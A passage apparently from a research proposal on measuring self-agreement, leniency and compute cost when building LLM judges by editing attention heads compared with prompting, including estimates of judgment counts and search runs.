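Self-agreement is harder to measure for an edit than for a prompted judge. An edited model will usually give the same probabilities when asked the same question twice, but this repeats only the last step of the procedure. The head search is partly random, so two searches with identical examples and wording can select different heads. The researchers would need to run the whole procedure twice and compare the resulting judges. Otherwise, they could mistake random variation between searches for an effect of wording.

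Accuracy alone would also miss some effects. A new wording might make the judge more lenient toward every summary without changing their ranking. Valentino and colleagues saw a related problem in Llama 3.2 3B, where steering one way generally helped with valid arguments and steering the other way helped with invalid ones. Reporting the average score, the ranking and the share of changed verdicts would distinguish these cases.

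With five questions, six criteria and 500 new pairs per criterion, a full comparison would require 75,000 judgments per method for each draw of examples, or 150,000 with both answer orders. Finding the edits would probably take more model runs. Two searches for each question and criterion make 60 searches, or about 11.5 million runs if each search took 192,000, as in the image experiments by Hojel and colleagues. A first test with two questions and three criteria would need only 12 searches. With 500 pairs per criterion, the sampling error on each accuracy would be about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a mismatch as large as the one in the table.
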